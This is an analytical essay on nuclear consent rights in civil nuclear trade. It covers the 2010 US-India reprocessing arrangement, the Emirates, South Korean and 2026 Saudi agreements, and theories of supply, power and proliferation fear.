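*US-India Meeting on Arrangements and Procedures for Reprocessing of US-obligated nuclear material* (2009), a leaked cable from the U.S. Mission in Vienna, describes the first day of talks, held in Vienna that July. Richard Stratford, the chief American negotiator, explained that his draft followed the safeguards at Japan's Rokkasho plant and the suspension terms agreed with Euratom. Ravi Grover, who led the Indian side, wanted compensation for suspensions, coverage of later plants and limits on consultations. He warned that stopping the plant for more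 than several days could affect electricity production, because the plant would hold little material in reserve.

The two governments announced the resulting arrangement in March 2010 and signed it on 30 July. Congress had given itself longer to review it than it has for other reprocessing approvals. According to Kerr and Nikitin, Congress had 30 days of continuous session to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, but did not pass one.

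The U.S.-Indian *Arrangements and Procedures* cover two new plants, including later expansions. Once India has established a plant, it notifies the United States of the plant's operator, location, type and capacity, and confirms the safeguards and physical protection. As with Japan and Euratom, Washington can only acknowledge the notice. For further plants, the two governments promise to "pursue the steps necessary", which include another submission to Congress. Indian officials told The Hindu that they could add capacity without new negotiations by expanding the first two plants.

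India must let the IAEA review the plant's design early, install its own instruments and take samples throughout the process. If the IAEA asks for a laboratory at the plant, India must provide one. Operators must clear the process lines once a year so that inspectors can measure the contents. Stratford justified this rule by citing unaccounted-for plutonium at a Japanese plant.

American officials may visit each plant in teams of up to ten to discuss physical protection, within six months of its start and then once every five years. They may see the perimeter, access points and central alarm station, but may not bring equipment, and Indian officials can restrict their access to protect sensitive areas.

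### How Washington can suspend its consent

Either government may suspend the arrangement, though in practice the clause matters mainly to the United States. The suspending government must determine that continued reprocessing would seriously threaten its national security or the physical protection of the plant or material, and that suspension is unavoidable. It makes both judgements itself, without needing approval from a court or an international body.

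The procedure has several steps:

1. The two governments consult, giving special consideration to India's electricity supply and economy.
2. The suspending government decides at its highest level and sends written reasons.
3. It suspends only the plant concerned, to the smallest extent necessary and for up to three months. It can extend this period by giving specific reasons in writing.
4. Within the first three months, both governments review at the highest level how to end the suspension.
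5. If the suspension lasts more than six months, they consult on compensation for lost electricity and broken contracts.

The last step requires the two sides to discuss compensation but does not require the United States to pay any. India can also keep reprocessing material subject to no American obligation during a suspension.

An agreed minute bars the United States from citing national security as grounds for suspension in order to settle a disagreement over India's fuel-cycle choices, gain a commercial advantage or hinder India's peaceful programme. The United States also may not use the clause to deal with differences over India's unsafeguarded activities so, on a plain reading, the growth of India's arsenal would not by itself justify a suspension. A new nuclear test would be harder to classify, since the United States could present it as a direct threat to its security. A test would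 also put the whole agreement at risk, because the Hyde Act ends the President's waivers if India tests again.

### India's terms compared with Japan's

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that only Japan and Euratom already had this kind of arrangement. It quotes Ted Jones of the U.S.-India Business Council as saying that India was "now in a special circle". India's terms resembled Japan's but were narrower in scope.

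| Term | Japan, 1988 | India, 2008 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered at the start | Tokai, Sellafield and La Hague | Two plants that India had yet to build |
| Adding plants | By notice, for plants listed as planned | Expansion of the two plants is covered; a third needs a new arrangement |
| Reprocessing abroad | Advance consent for Britain and France | No advance consent; each transfer needs American agreement |
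| IAEA safeguards | On all nuclear material | On civil facilities; the military programme is outside |
| Grounds for suspension | Exceptional risk of proliferation or threat to national security | Serious threat to national security or physical protection |
| Length of suspension | No longer than necessary | Up to three months, but extendable |
| Economic effects | The suspending side must consider them | The same, with talks on compensation after six months |
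| Length of agreement | 30 years, then until either side gives six months' notice | 40 years, then ten-year renewals; either side may end it early on a year's notice |

India never joined the NPT, so breaches of that treaty, which are grounds for suspension under Japan's clause, could not apply to it. India obtained more detailed protection against a long suspension than Japan did, although it had accepted fewer limits on its nuclear programme.

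### Did the United States keep any control?

Supporters can argue that it did. India had to accept modern safeguards at plants that might otherwise have had none, and it cannot add a third plant without going back to Congress. The United States can also suspend reprocessing on its own judgement.

However, the United States gave its approval before India had designed the plants, and it cannot reject a plant when India notifies it. GAO's 1988 objection to Japan's agreement applies here too. The timely-warning test is also hard to apply to a country that already has nuclear weapons.

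The consent is best understood as a set of conditions for running the plants, with a power to intervene in an emergency. Outside an emergency, Washington has almost no say in whether India reprocesses.

Some Indians thought the United States had kept too much control. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, argued that the American right to suspend was unfettered and that political assurances could not offset a legal power written into the text. Indian officials also objected to the site visits, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that they opposed direct American oversight as a matter of sovereignty. Grover had also tried to limit consultations in Vienna, with wording that Stratford thought might suggest "a large amount of suspicion".

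Chellaney is right that the United States would judge for itself whether a threat existed, but "unfettered" goes too far. The text requires consultation and excludes disputes over nuclear activities, as Varadarajan (2010) reported in *U.S. can suspend reprocessing if ‘national security’ is threatened*. If Washington ignored those limits, India would have a strong legal argument for continuing to reprocess.

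In practice, Washington's power to enforce a suspension would depend on how much India still needed American fuel, parts and services.

### The position in 2026

So far, India has needed very little from American reactor suppliers. No American company has built a reactor in India under the 2008 agreement, and Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047* (2026) shows that Westinghouse was still discussing six reactors at Kovvada, Andhra Pradesh, in September 2026.

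The Congressional Research Service reported some years ago that India had built neither of the two reprocessing plants, and India does not appear to have notified Washington of one since. Without American reactors, India has had little reason to build a special plant for their fuel. It has probably never used the consent, which took five years to negotiate.

The main commercial obstacle was India's 2010 liability law, which exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. In December 2025 India enacted a replacement, the SHANTI Act. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reports that the act repeals the liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, and lets private companies into the nuclear industry. Reprocessing remains with the central government and institutions it wholly owns, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The act takes effect only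 on dates the government sets. In August 2026, officials published draft rules and asked for comments by 4 September, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026).

The United States also passed a law in December 2025 that classes India as an "ally or partner nation", according to the text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *International Nuclear Energy* (2026). The law requires the State Department to set up regular talks with India on how the 2008 agreement is working and on India's liability rules. The department must report to Congress within 180 days and then annually for five years. The law leaves Section 123 unchanged, and neither country's legislation alters the terms for reprocessing.

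Plans to make more reactor parts in India could narrow American consent rights. World Nuclear News' *Modi, Trump commit to US-India partnership* says the two leaders pledged to build American-designed reactors with "large scale localisation and possible technology transfer". The 2008 agreement ties the consent right to transferred material and equipment, such as pressure vessels and coolant pumps. If India made those parts itself and bought its fuel elsewhere, it could run an American-designed reactor and argue that it needed no American permission to reprocess the spent fuel.

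## 2009 to 2026: what the Emirates, South Korea and Saudi Arabia accepted

India got its terms when France and Russia were also ready to sell it reactors. The United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Saudi Arabia negotiated with Washington under similar competition. Even so, the Emirates accepted stricter terms than almost any other American partner, while Saudi Arabia obtained lighter inspections and a possible path to enrichment.

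### The Emirates and the "gold standard"

In a 2008 policy paper, the Emirates decided against making their own nuclear fuel and renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Their 2009 agreement with the United States made that policy binding. It also required them to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an otherwise optional extension of a country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

Governments drew up the protocol in the 1990s, after Iraq and North Korea showed that inspectors who checked only declared nuclear material could miss a secret weapons programme. It lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. They can also take environmental samples over a wide area and ask to see undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours tight controls, 144 states and Euratom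 have ratified a version of it.

American officials came to call the Emirates' terms the "gold standard". Some use the phrase only for the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, while others include the protocol. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts only two of 26 agreements that meet the fuller definition, those with the Emirates and Taiwan.

In return, the Emirates asked for and received a US promise of terms no less favourable than those given to any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another such state gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for talks on an amendment. The ban would not lift automatically, because Washington would have to agree to the amendment and send it to Congress.

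The Emirates probably gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium. A country with a handful of reactors can buy enriched uranium more cheaply than it can make it, and the promise reassured governments that might have opposed a nuclear programme in the Gulf.

In December 2009 the Emirates ordered four reactors from the South Korean company KEPCO, turning down French and American-Japanese bids. The United States had therefore obtained its strictest terms from a customer that bought its reactors elsewhere. It still had some influence over the sale, because KEPCO's design drew on American technology and needed American export approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) says that other countries' exports to Saudi Arabia might also need American consent if they contain American technology.

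### South Korea's route to consent

South Korea has a much larger nuclear industry than the Emirates and wanted advance consent like Japan's. Its 2015 agreement instead gave it a procedure for requesting consent. South Korea may enrich American-obligated uranium to below 20% if the two governments agree in writing after consultations in a high-level commission that the agreement created.

The 2015 agreement handles reprocessing in a similar way. In 2011 the two countries had begun a ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing, an electrochemical method that leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. The agreement allowed some early research steps at named Korean laboratories and left the rest for consultations after the study. American officials opposed Korean enrichment for the next ten years, so Seoul could raise the subject in the commission but did not get permission to enrich.

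Washington changed its position in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet after a summit between Presidents Trump and Lee Jae Myung, it said it would support the process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the 2015 agreement and American law. This political commitment did not itself give consent. The two governments still had to agree on facilities, limits and safeguards, and reprocessing would normally require a subsequent arrangement under Section 131.

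*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal talks on the fact sheet's security and economic items opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026. The two sides planned another round for July but had not set a date when South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to speed up the talks. *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (Prokerala, 2026) links the delay to Washington's preoccupation with the Middle East.

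The talks do not appear to have produced any consent to enrichment or reprocessing by early December. The Arms Control Association says the talks cover the scope of a Korean enrichment programme, without any transfer of American technology.

On a plain reading of Section 123, South Korea would need no American consent to enrich unobligated uranium in a plant it had built without American technology, but it has sought American support anyway. Its reactors need imported fuel, and its 1992 declaration with North Korea renounced both enrichment and reprocessing. It also relies on the United States for its defence, which gives Washington influence unrelated to uranium supply.

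### The Saudi path to enrichment

Earlier American administrations negotiated with Saudi Arabia for more than a decade, but the talks stalled because the kingdom would neither renounce enrichment and reprocessing nor accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the 30-year agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed two days later. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

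The agreement sets out a path to enrichment on Saudi soil:

1. A two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study begins once the agreement takes effect. (Conversion turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges spin.) The study considers commercial prospects, proliferation risks, and whether the IAEA could safeguard the technology.
2. The governments then consult on transferring enrichment technology. They must agree in writing before Saudi Arabia enriches any uranium that the agreement covers.
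3. A plant using American technology may enrich uranium to no more than 5% uranium-235.
4. The limit can rise to 20% after a second joint study of enrichment at that level.

Enriching uranium to either limit takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By the standard formula, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, enriching natural uranium to 5% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, for the same amount of uranium-235. Enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths. The AP1000 reactors that the American company Westinghouse hopes to sell Saudi Arabia need no more than 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% would be useful for some advanced and small reactors.

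The United States is not obliged to supply enrichment technology and has never supplied it to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Trump wrote in July that there would be "no enrichment of material", but the agreement contains no such ban. Wright came closer to the text when he said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, because it did not yet have a reactor.

### Inspections without the Additional Protocol

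In place of the protocol, the two countries negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which IAEA inspectors would carry out. The IAEA's board must approve it before nuclear cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia would declare its "covered sites", describe every building there and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors could enter a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there.

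These rules go beyond Saudi Arabia's existing safeguards, but they apply only where it carries out activities under the agreement. They apparently would not cover uranium mining that Saudi Arabia did alone. Inspectors also seem to have no right to visit an undeclared site. If a visit to a covered site left a question unanswered, the two governments would consult the IAEA about what to do.

Menton points out that every US partner except Argentina and Brazil has accepted the protocol, correcting Wright's suggestion that only two had. Argentina and Brazil belong to a regional inspection system.

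The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which since 2011 have called for an Additional Protocol before any transfer of enrichment technology, though "pending this" they accept other suitable safeguards that the IAEA's board has approved. The administration could argue that its bilateral agreement qualifies. But "pending this" seems to imply that the recipient is on its way to adopting the protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused to do. In any case, the guidelines do not bind the group's members.

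### The side letters and the consent rights that remain

Two side letters went to Congress with the agreement, and both remain classified. One reportedly gives American suppliers preference in Saudi reactor orders. The letters may also cover a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the technology.

*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes another term, reported by *The Wall Street Journal*. If the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another country. Critics see this as an escape route. But if the report is accurate, it also implies that Saudi Arabia has agreed to wait, a temporary version of the Emirates' permanent promise, even though Section 123 gives Washington no control over a wholly Saudi plant.

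The Saudi agreement keeps all the ordinary consent rights. According to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that opposes the deal, Saudi Arabia needs prior American approval to reprocess spent fuel, alter sensitive nuclear material or retransfer what it receives, and may not use any of it for military purposes. The enrichment clause is also a consent right, since nothing happens under it until the United States agrees in writing.

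| Term | Emirates, 2009 | South Korea, 2015 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching obligated uranium | None on its territory | Below 20%, with written American agreement | Up to 5%, then 20%, with written American agreement after joint studies |
| Reprocessing obligated fuel | None on its territory | Some research steps allowed; the rest needs consent | Needs consent |
| Retransfer | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |
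| Enrichment with its own material and technology | The promise forbids it | Outside American consent rights | No ban in the public text; press reports of a ten-year wait |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol | Additional Protocol | Bilateral arrangement for covered sites |

### The case for the Saudi agreement and the case against

The administration argues that the agreement will bring American companies a market they would otherwise lose and a long-term say in the Saudi programme. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* quotes a document in which the administration blamed earlier "policies of inaction and indecision" for helping foreign competitors. Saudi Arabia promises to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. The reactor orders could be worth tens of billions of dollars. The administration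 also argues that the agreement's non-proliferation terms are strong, and that Saudi Arabia has repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

Critics cite Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's 2018 statement that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". They fear that the kingdom could seize an American-run plant after a break with Washington or a change of regime, or learn enough from it to build another. They also expect Iran to resist limits on its own enrichment if the United States is helping its rival obtain the same technology.

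The critics have the stronger argument on inspections. Checks at covered sites might catch Saudi Arabia diverting material from a plant that Americans helped to build, but a government that wanted a secret weapons programme would put it somewhere else, and centrifuge plants are small enough to hide. AIPAC's *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026) quotes the administration's own assessment, in which it concedes that the protocol would give the IAEA "additional confidence" that Saudi Arabia had no undeclared activities. AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group, also wants any agreement to come with progress towards normal relations between Saudi Arabia and Israel.

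The enrichment clause is harder to judge, because the United States can still refuse. Menton thinks the joint study may only postpone the question, since Saudi enrichment has no obvious commercial case at present. Refusing would be harder, though, if the study supported enrichment and reactor contracts were waiting for signature. The clause has also given other countries an argument for better terms. Four days after the signing, a Korea Times editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), cited the Saudi terms in demanding better ones for Seoul. The Emirates could now ask to reopen their agreement too.

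### Has it entered into force?

The Saudi agreement had not taken effect by 3 December 2026. Because it meets all nine conditions in Section 123, it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it. Ninety calendar days had ended on 22 November, but recesses had lengthened the review period, so it was still running in December.

House Democrats announced a resolution of disapproval in September. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) described the resolution as unlikely to pass both houses. Trump could also veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of each house. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a 3 December analysis from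 a research institute on the Gulf states, the agreement would probably take effect later that month.

Trade might not start as soon as the agreement enters into force. The day after Saudi Arabia signed, Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia has not publicly accepted one. Democrats also take control of Congress in January and could try to attach conditions to exports, as an earlier Congress did with China.

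### Did competition weaken American consent rights?

American companies have lost the reactor market. The International Energy Agency counted 52 reactors whose construction began between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 25 were Chinese designs and 23 were Russian. The other four were two South Korean reactors in South Korea and two French ones in Britain. Nearly all the Chinese reactors are in China, while about 18 of the Russian ones are abroad, which gives Russia more than four-fifths of the exports begun in those years. Russia also has about 40% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity.

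Saudi Arabia asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid on its first two reactors. American companies could not sell it reactors without a 123 agreement, and the other suppliers' governments generally ask for fewer assurances than Washington does. Saudi Arabia could therefore refuse the gold standard for years without giving up its plans for nuclear power.

But competition explains less about what Washington finally conceded. FDD notes that there is no public evidence that Russia or China offered Saudi Arabia enrichment. Russia's state company, Rosatom, prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. South Korea is not a fully independent alternative, because its reactors use American technology. If the United States had only been matching its rivals, it could have dropped its demand for a permanent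 ban without setting out a path to enrichment.

The timing also suggests that American policy changed. In 2009 the Emirates could choose among several reactor suppliers, and Russia was already the largest enricher, yet they accepted the gold standard. In 2014 the United States let an agreement with Vietnam take effect without a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing, while still demanding one from Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes this demand to greater concern about proliferation in the Middle East. All these countries could buy from much the same companies, so differences in American policy must explain much of the difference in terms.

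Rubio's record shows how far that policy moved. As a senator, he wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and accept the Additional Protocol. As Secretary of State, he helped send Congress an agreement that required neither. The war with Iran may have contributed to the change. Gavito (2026), in *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, sees the deal as part of an effort to repair the damage the war had done to relations with Gulf allies.

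South Korea fits this explanation better than the one about rival sellers. Washington's 2025 commitment on enrichment was part of a wider bargain that included Korean investment in the United States and cooperation on shipbuilding. The United States also wants Korean help with its own reactors. In October 2026 an American official called Korean companies "almost mandatory" partners in nuclear expansion (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). Seoul's bargaining power came at least partly from what it could supply.

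The two explanations overlap, because winning back reactor sales was one of the administration's new priorities. Competition probably explains why Saudi Arabia could hold out, and the change in priorities explains why Washington gave way when it did. Washington mainly gave up the extra promise about a partner's own nuclear activities and the inspections that went with it, but the text still includes its consent rights over supplied goods.

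Looser terms could even extend American consent rights. If Saudi Arabia buys AP1000s, the United States will have a consent right over the plutonium they produce, whoever supplies the fuel. It will have no such right if Saudi Arabia buys Russian reactors and Russian fuel. This is the best argument for the administration's bargain, but it depends on sales, and American companies have yet to build a reactor in India under the 2008 agreement.

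## Why consent rights usually run from the stronger state to the weaker

The United States holds most of the important consent rights in nuclear trade. It is usually the stronger party, and for decades it was also the main seller of enriched uranium and reactors. Either its power or its sales could explain why it holds these rights, and American agreements alone are not enough to tell which. The cases in which Canada, Australia and Urenco's home governments set terms for larger states are better evidence.

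Four explanations are plausible:

- Control of supply. A state gets consent rights by selling something the buyer needs and cannot easily replace. Small suppliers should then be able to bind large buyers, and terms should loosen as new sellers appear.
- Power and security dependence. A state that protects another can demand consent rights in return, whoever sells the fuel. Small suppliers should then fail against large buyers.
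- Fear of the bomb. States with nuclear weapons want to keep others from getting them. Terms should then be strictest for the most worrying recipients, and recognised nuclear powers should escape them.
- Domestic law. Legislators fix minimum terms, and negotiators cannot go below them. Terms should then change when the law does and differ little between recipients.

### The cases side by side

In this table, "stronger" refers to overall economic and military weight.

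| Supplier | Recipient | Stronger side | Who holds consent | How strict | Fits | Hard to square with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Euratom, 1958 | Supplier | Nobody, for reprocessing | No general right | None of the four | Supply, power |
| United States | Euratom, 1978–1995 | Supplier | Nobody, for reprocessing | Demanded but not obtained | Supply | Power, law |
| United States | Euratom, 1996 | Supplier | United States | Advance consent, almost impossible to withdraw | Supply | Power |
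| United States | Japan, 1977–1988 | Supplier | United States | Case by case, with no outright refusal | Supply, power | Fear, since West Germany escaped |
| United States | Japan, 1988 | Supplier | Both on paper, mainly the United States in practice | Thirty years' advance consent | Low fear of a trusted ally | Supply |
| Canada | Euratom and Japan, 1977 | Recipients | Canada | Accepted in principle after a year's embargo | Supply, fear | Power |
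| Australia and Canada | United States, about 1980 | Recipient | Australia and Canada | Matches American rights over them | Supply | Power, fear |
| Britain, the Netherlands and Germany | United States, 1992 | Recipient | Nobody; the limit is fixed | Peaceful use only | Supply | Power |
| United States | India, 1963–1993 | Supplier | United States, though India disputed it | Weak once American supply stopped | Supply | Power |
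| United States | India, 2010 | Supplier | Both on paper, mainly the United States in practice | Advance consent for two plants | Supply | Fear |
| Australia | India, 2014–2026 | Recipient | Australia | Almost 12 years before an arrangement for exports | Supply, fear | Power |
| United States | Emirates, 2009 | Supplier | No approval to seek | Outright ban on enrichment and reprocessing | Fear | Supply |
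| United States | Saudi Arabia, 2026 (not yet in force) | Supplier | United States | Written agreement before any enrichment | Supply | Fear |

The fourth column is weaker evidence than it seems, because a consent right is by definition a supplier's right. A better test is whether suppliers weaker than their recipients obtained one. Such suppliers appear in four of the thirteen rows, and in all four they obtained conditions on the stronger recipient, although Urenco's home governments got only a fixed limit. They probably could not have done so if power alone produced consent rights. However, the sample is small, and a weak supplier that asked for conditions and was refused might have left no agreement to study.

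The strictness of an agreement's terms is also a poor measure of which state had more bargaining power. The Emirates accepted stricter terms than Japan but probably gave up less, because they had already decided against making their own fuel. A simple model of the bargain can account for this.

### When a recipient accepts

A government deciding whether to accept a consent right can ask what the supply is worth, how likely the supplier is to refuse something it later wants, and how much that refusal would hurt. It then compares the result with its best alternative, which might be another seller, its own production, or no reactor at all. It accepts if:

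value of supply − (chance of refusal × loss from refusal) ≥ value of best alternative

Suppose the supply is worth 100 in arbitrary units, the chance of refusal is 20%, and a refusal would cause a loss of 200. The offer is worth 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60, so a recipient whose best alternative is worth 40 accepts. If a new seller raises the value of that alternative to 75, the recipient turns the offer down unless the supplier softens its terms.

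The supplier can do so in three ways. It can cut the chance of refusal to 12.5%, since 100 − 0.125 × 200 = 75. Advance consent lowers this chance, and Euratom's terms brought it close to zero. The supplier can also limit the damage from a refusal to 125. India sought roughly this when it asked for short suspensions and compensation. Or the supplier can raise the value of the supply to 115, as Congress tried to do in 1978 by offering fuel guarantees.

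The Emirates also fit the model, because a country readily accepts strict limits on something it does not want to do. If a country has almost no wish to enrich, a ban on enrichment might reduce the offer's value to it by only 5. The offer is then worth 95 even if refusal is certain, which is still better than an alternative worth 75. The same reasoning applies to the United States when it accepted Australian and Canadian rights over reprocessing.

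The political scientists Bell and Tretter (2023) expect that Washington will have to "pay more" for future non-proliferation deals. The Saudi terms are consistent with that forecast, although American priorities had changed, not just Saudi Arabia's alternatives.

### When a recipient obeys a refusal

The recipient must comply with consent rights as well as agree to them. By the time a supplier refuses a request, the recipient already has the fuel, so it will obey only if continued supply is worth more to it than going ahead without consent.

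The recipient whose alternative was worth 40 would lose 200 by obeying the refusal. If it defied the supplier and lost the supply, it would lose at most 60, because it could fall back on the alternative. Even without an alternative, it would lose at most 100. On these numbers it should defy the supplier, unless the supplier can threaten further losses of more than 140. Those might come from the withdrawal of military protection, lost trade in other goods, or other sellers joining the embargo. If the recipient sees only an even chance that the supplier will carry out its threats, the total threatened loss, including the loss of supply, must exceed 400 to make obeying the better choice.

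If obeying a milder demand means a loss of 30 for the recipient, the prospect of losing 60 is enough to make it comply. This may be why American consent rights had more effect on how Japan handled its plutonium than on whether it produced any. Japan could arrange an armed escort for a shipment at modest cost, but giving up reprocessing would have meant abandoning a national programme.

The condition also helps explain the Tarapur case. Once Washington had cut off the fuel, India could neither gain American deliveries by obeying nor lose them by refusing. With Euratom, the annual waivers made the threat of a cutoff hard to believe.

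However, a government that expects to defy any serious refusal will not count the model's full 200 as a risk when it signs, so it may accept terms that a more scrupulous government would reject. Suppliers therefore have reason to distrust a consent right they obtained too easily.

Few refusals are on record, but this is also hard to interpret. Suppliers may avoid refusing when they expect the recipient to ignore them, so a consent right that nobody has used could be either very effective or worthless.

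### Why strong states are usually the suppliers

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how trade produces political influence. Hirschman's "influence effect" comes from the power to interrupt trade. A government gains influence over a trading partner when an interruption would hurt the partner more than the government's own country, particularly if the partner would need a long time to find other buyers or sellers.

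On this account, size matters because the same trade makes up a larger share of a smaller economy. If a $10 trillion economy and a $200 billion economy trade $10 billion a year, that trade equals 0.1% of the larger economy and 5% of the smaller one. The smaller country therefore has more to lose if the trade stops, which gives large states an advantage in most bargains without any use of military power.

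The larger country's advantage disappears when the smaller one sells something scarce. Canada's uranium was a tiny part of Europe's total imports in 1977, but reactor operators could not replace it with other kinds of goods. Canada's leverage depended on how soon they could buy uranium elsewhere.

A supplier must also choose to use its bargaining power to get a consent right. It could ask for a higher price or political support instead. In 1958 the United States apparently put European unity first, which would explain the first row of the table.

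*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends the argument from pairs of trading partners to whole networks. It describes a "chokepoint effect", in which a state cuts others off from a hub that they cannot easily avoid. The main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT began in 1977 with about 500 firms in 22 countries, and it grew because each new member made it more useful to the rest. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

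A state can use such a hub against others only if it has legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that can order the operator to act. The United States could cut others off from SWIFT, but only with its European allies, because SWIFT is headquartered near Brussels. It could use internet hubs on its territory to collect information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries out of the network. Farrell and Newman conclude that this kind of coercion does not simply follow market size or military strength.

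American enrichment was a chokepoint in the 1960s because practically every Western reactor operator needed it, the plants were on American territory, and Congress had given officials control over exports. Once Urenco and Eurodif were producing, several governments controlled enrichment plants and had to coordinate if they wanted to deny anyone fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was partly an attempt to do that. Uranium ore fits Farrell and Newman's theory less well, because they exclude commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. Canada's success in 1977 depended on a temporary shortage.

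This largely explains why consent rights usually run from strong states to weak ones. Enrichment plants and reactors need a lot of capital and engineering, and the United States built its first enrichment plants to make bombs. The wealth and military ambition that made it powerful also gave it nuclear goods to sell. Uranium deposits depend on geology, which is why some exceptions involve countries such as Australia and Canada. Urenco is an exception for a different reason, because medium-sized states jointly developed a technology that a larger state later wanted.

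### What military protection can buy

Power could still matter in its own right, because controlling supply is often not enough to enforce a consent right. The best evidence comes from American attempts to stop allies from building nuclear weapons.

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) examines West Germany's interest in the bomb from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that an exposed ally may want the bomb even when it has an American security guarantee, because it can never be sure that its protector will stay. The usual view was that the guarantee removed the ally's reason for wanting the bomb. In Gerzhoy's argument, the protector must also threaten to leave if the ally keeps pursuing the bomb, and promise to stay if it stops. The threat works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces. In Gerzhoy's account, West Germany gave way only under this combination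 of threats and assurances.

Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found the German case convincing. In *Article Review 50* (2016), he cited Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. He also asked why allies would start programmes if they could foresee such pressure. One possible answer is that Washington had no reputation for punishing proliferation until the 1970s.

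*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) combines statistics on states from 1950 to 2000 with studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It finds that, from the late 1970s, American sanctions failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting them. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions looked less effective than they were. Consent rights may have a similar hidden effect if utilities and governments drop projects they expect Washington to block.

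Alexander Lanoszka is more sceptical about American coercion. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) points out that threatening to abandon an ally increases the fear that made it want a bomb. Lanoszka considers South Korea, the standard success story, an easy target. It continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s, after Washington had apparently shut down its weapons programme. He expects economic and technological pressure to work better than threats to withdraw troops, provided the ally needs what the United States supplies.

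All of this research concerns weapons, and an ally that gives up a bomb may still insist on a civil plutonium programme. West Germany and Japan both relied on American protection but kept enrichment and reprocessing, which is strong evidence that a protector cannot dictate an ally's fuel cycle. Miller's findings do not settle the question, because they do not separate economic from security dependence.

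South Korea is the best case for the power explanation, because it has sought American support even for enrichment that seems to fall outside American consent rights. Its dependence on American troops is probably one reason.

An alliance can also restrain the protector, as it restrained Carter and Reagan in their dealings with Japan. A government that wants an ally's bases and diplomatic support will hesitate to punish it over spent fuel. Security dependence therefore makes a refusal harder for the ally to ignore, but also harder for the protector to issue.

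### Fear of the bomb

Fear of nuclear proliferation explains why suppliers attach consent rights to plutonium and enriched uranium but not to the electricity from a power station. It also helps explain why Canada and the United States both tightened their terms after India's 1974 test. Section 123 imposes fewer requirements on recognised nuclear-weapon states, as one would expect if the purpose were to stop new states from getting the bomb.

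But even those states need American approval to reprocess. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, has consent rights over the uranium it sells to the United States, which has thousands of them. Both arrangements suggest that consent rights are not only a way for nuclear powers to police other states.

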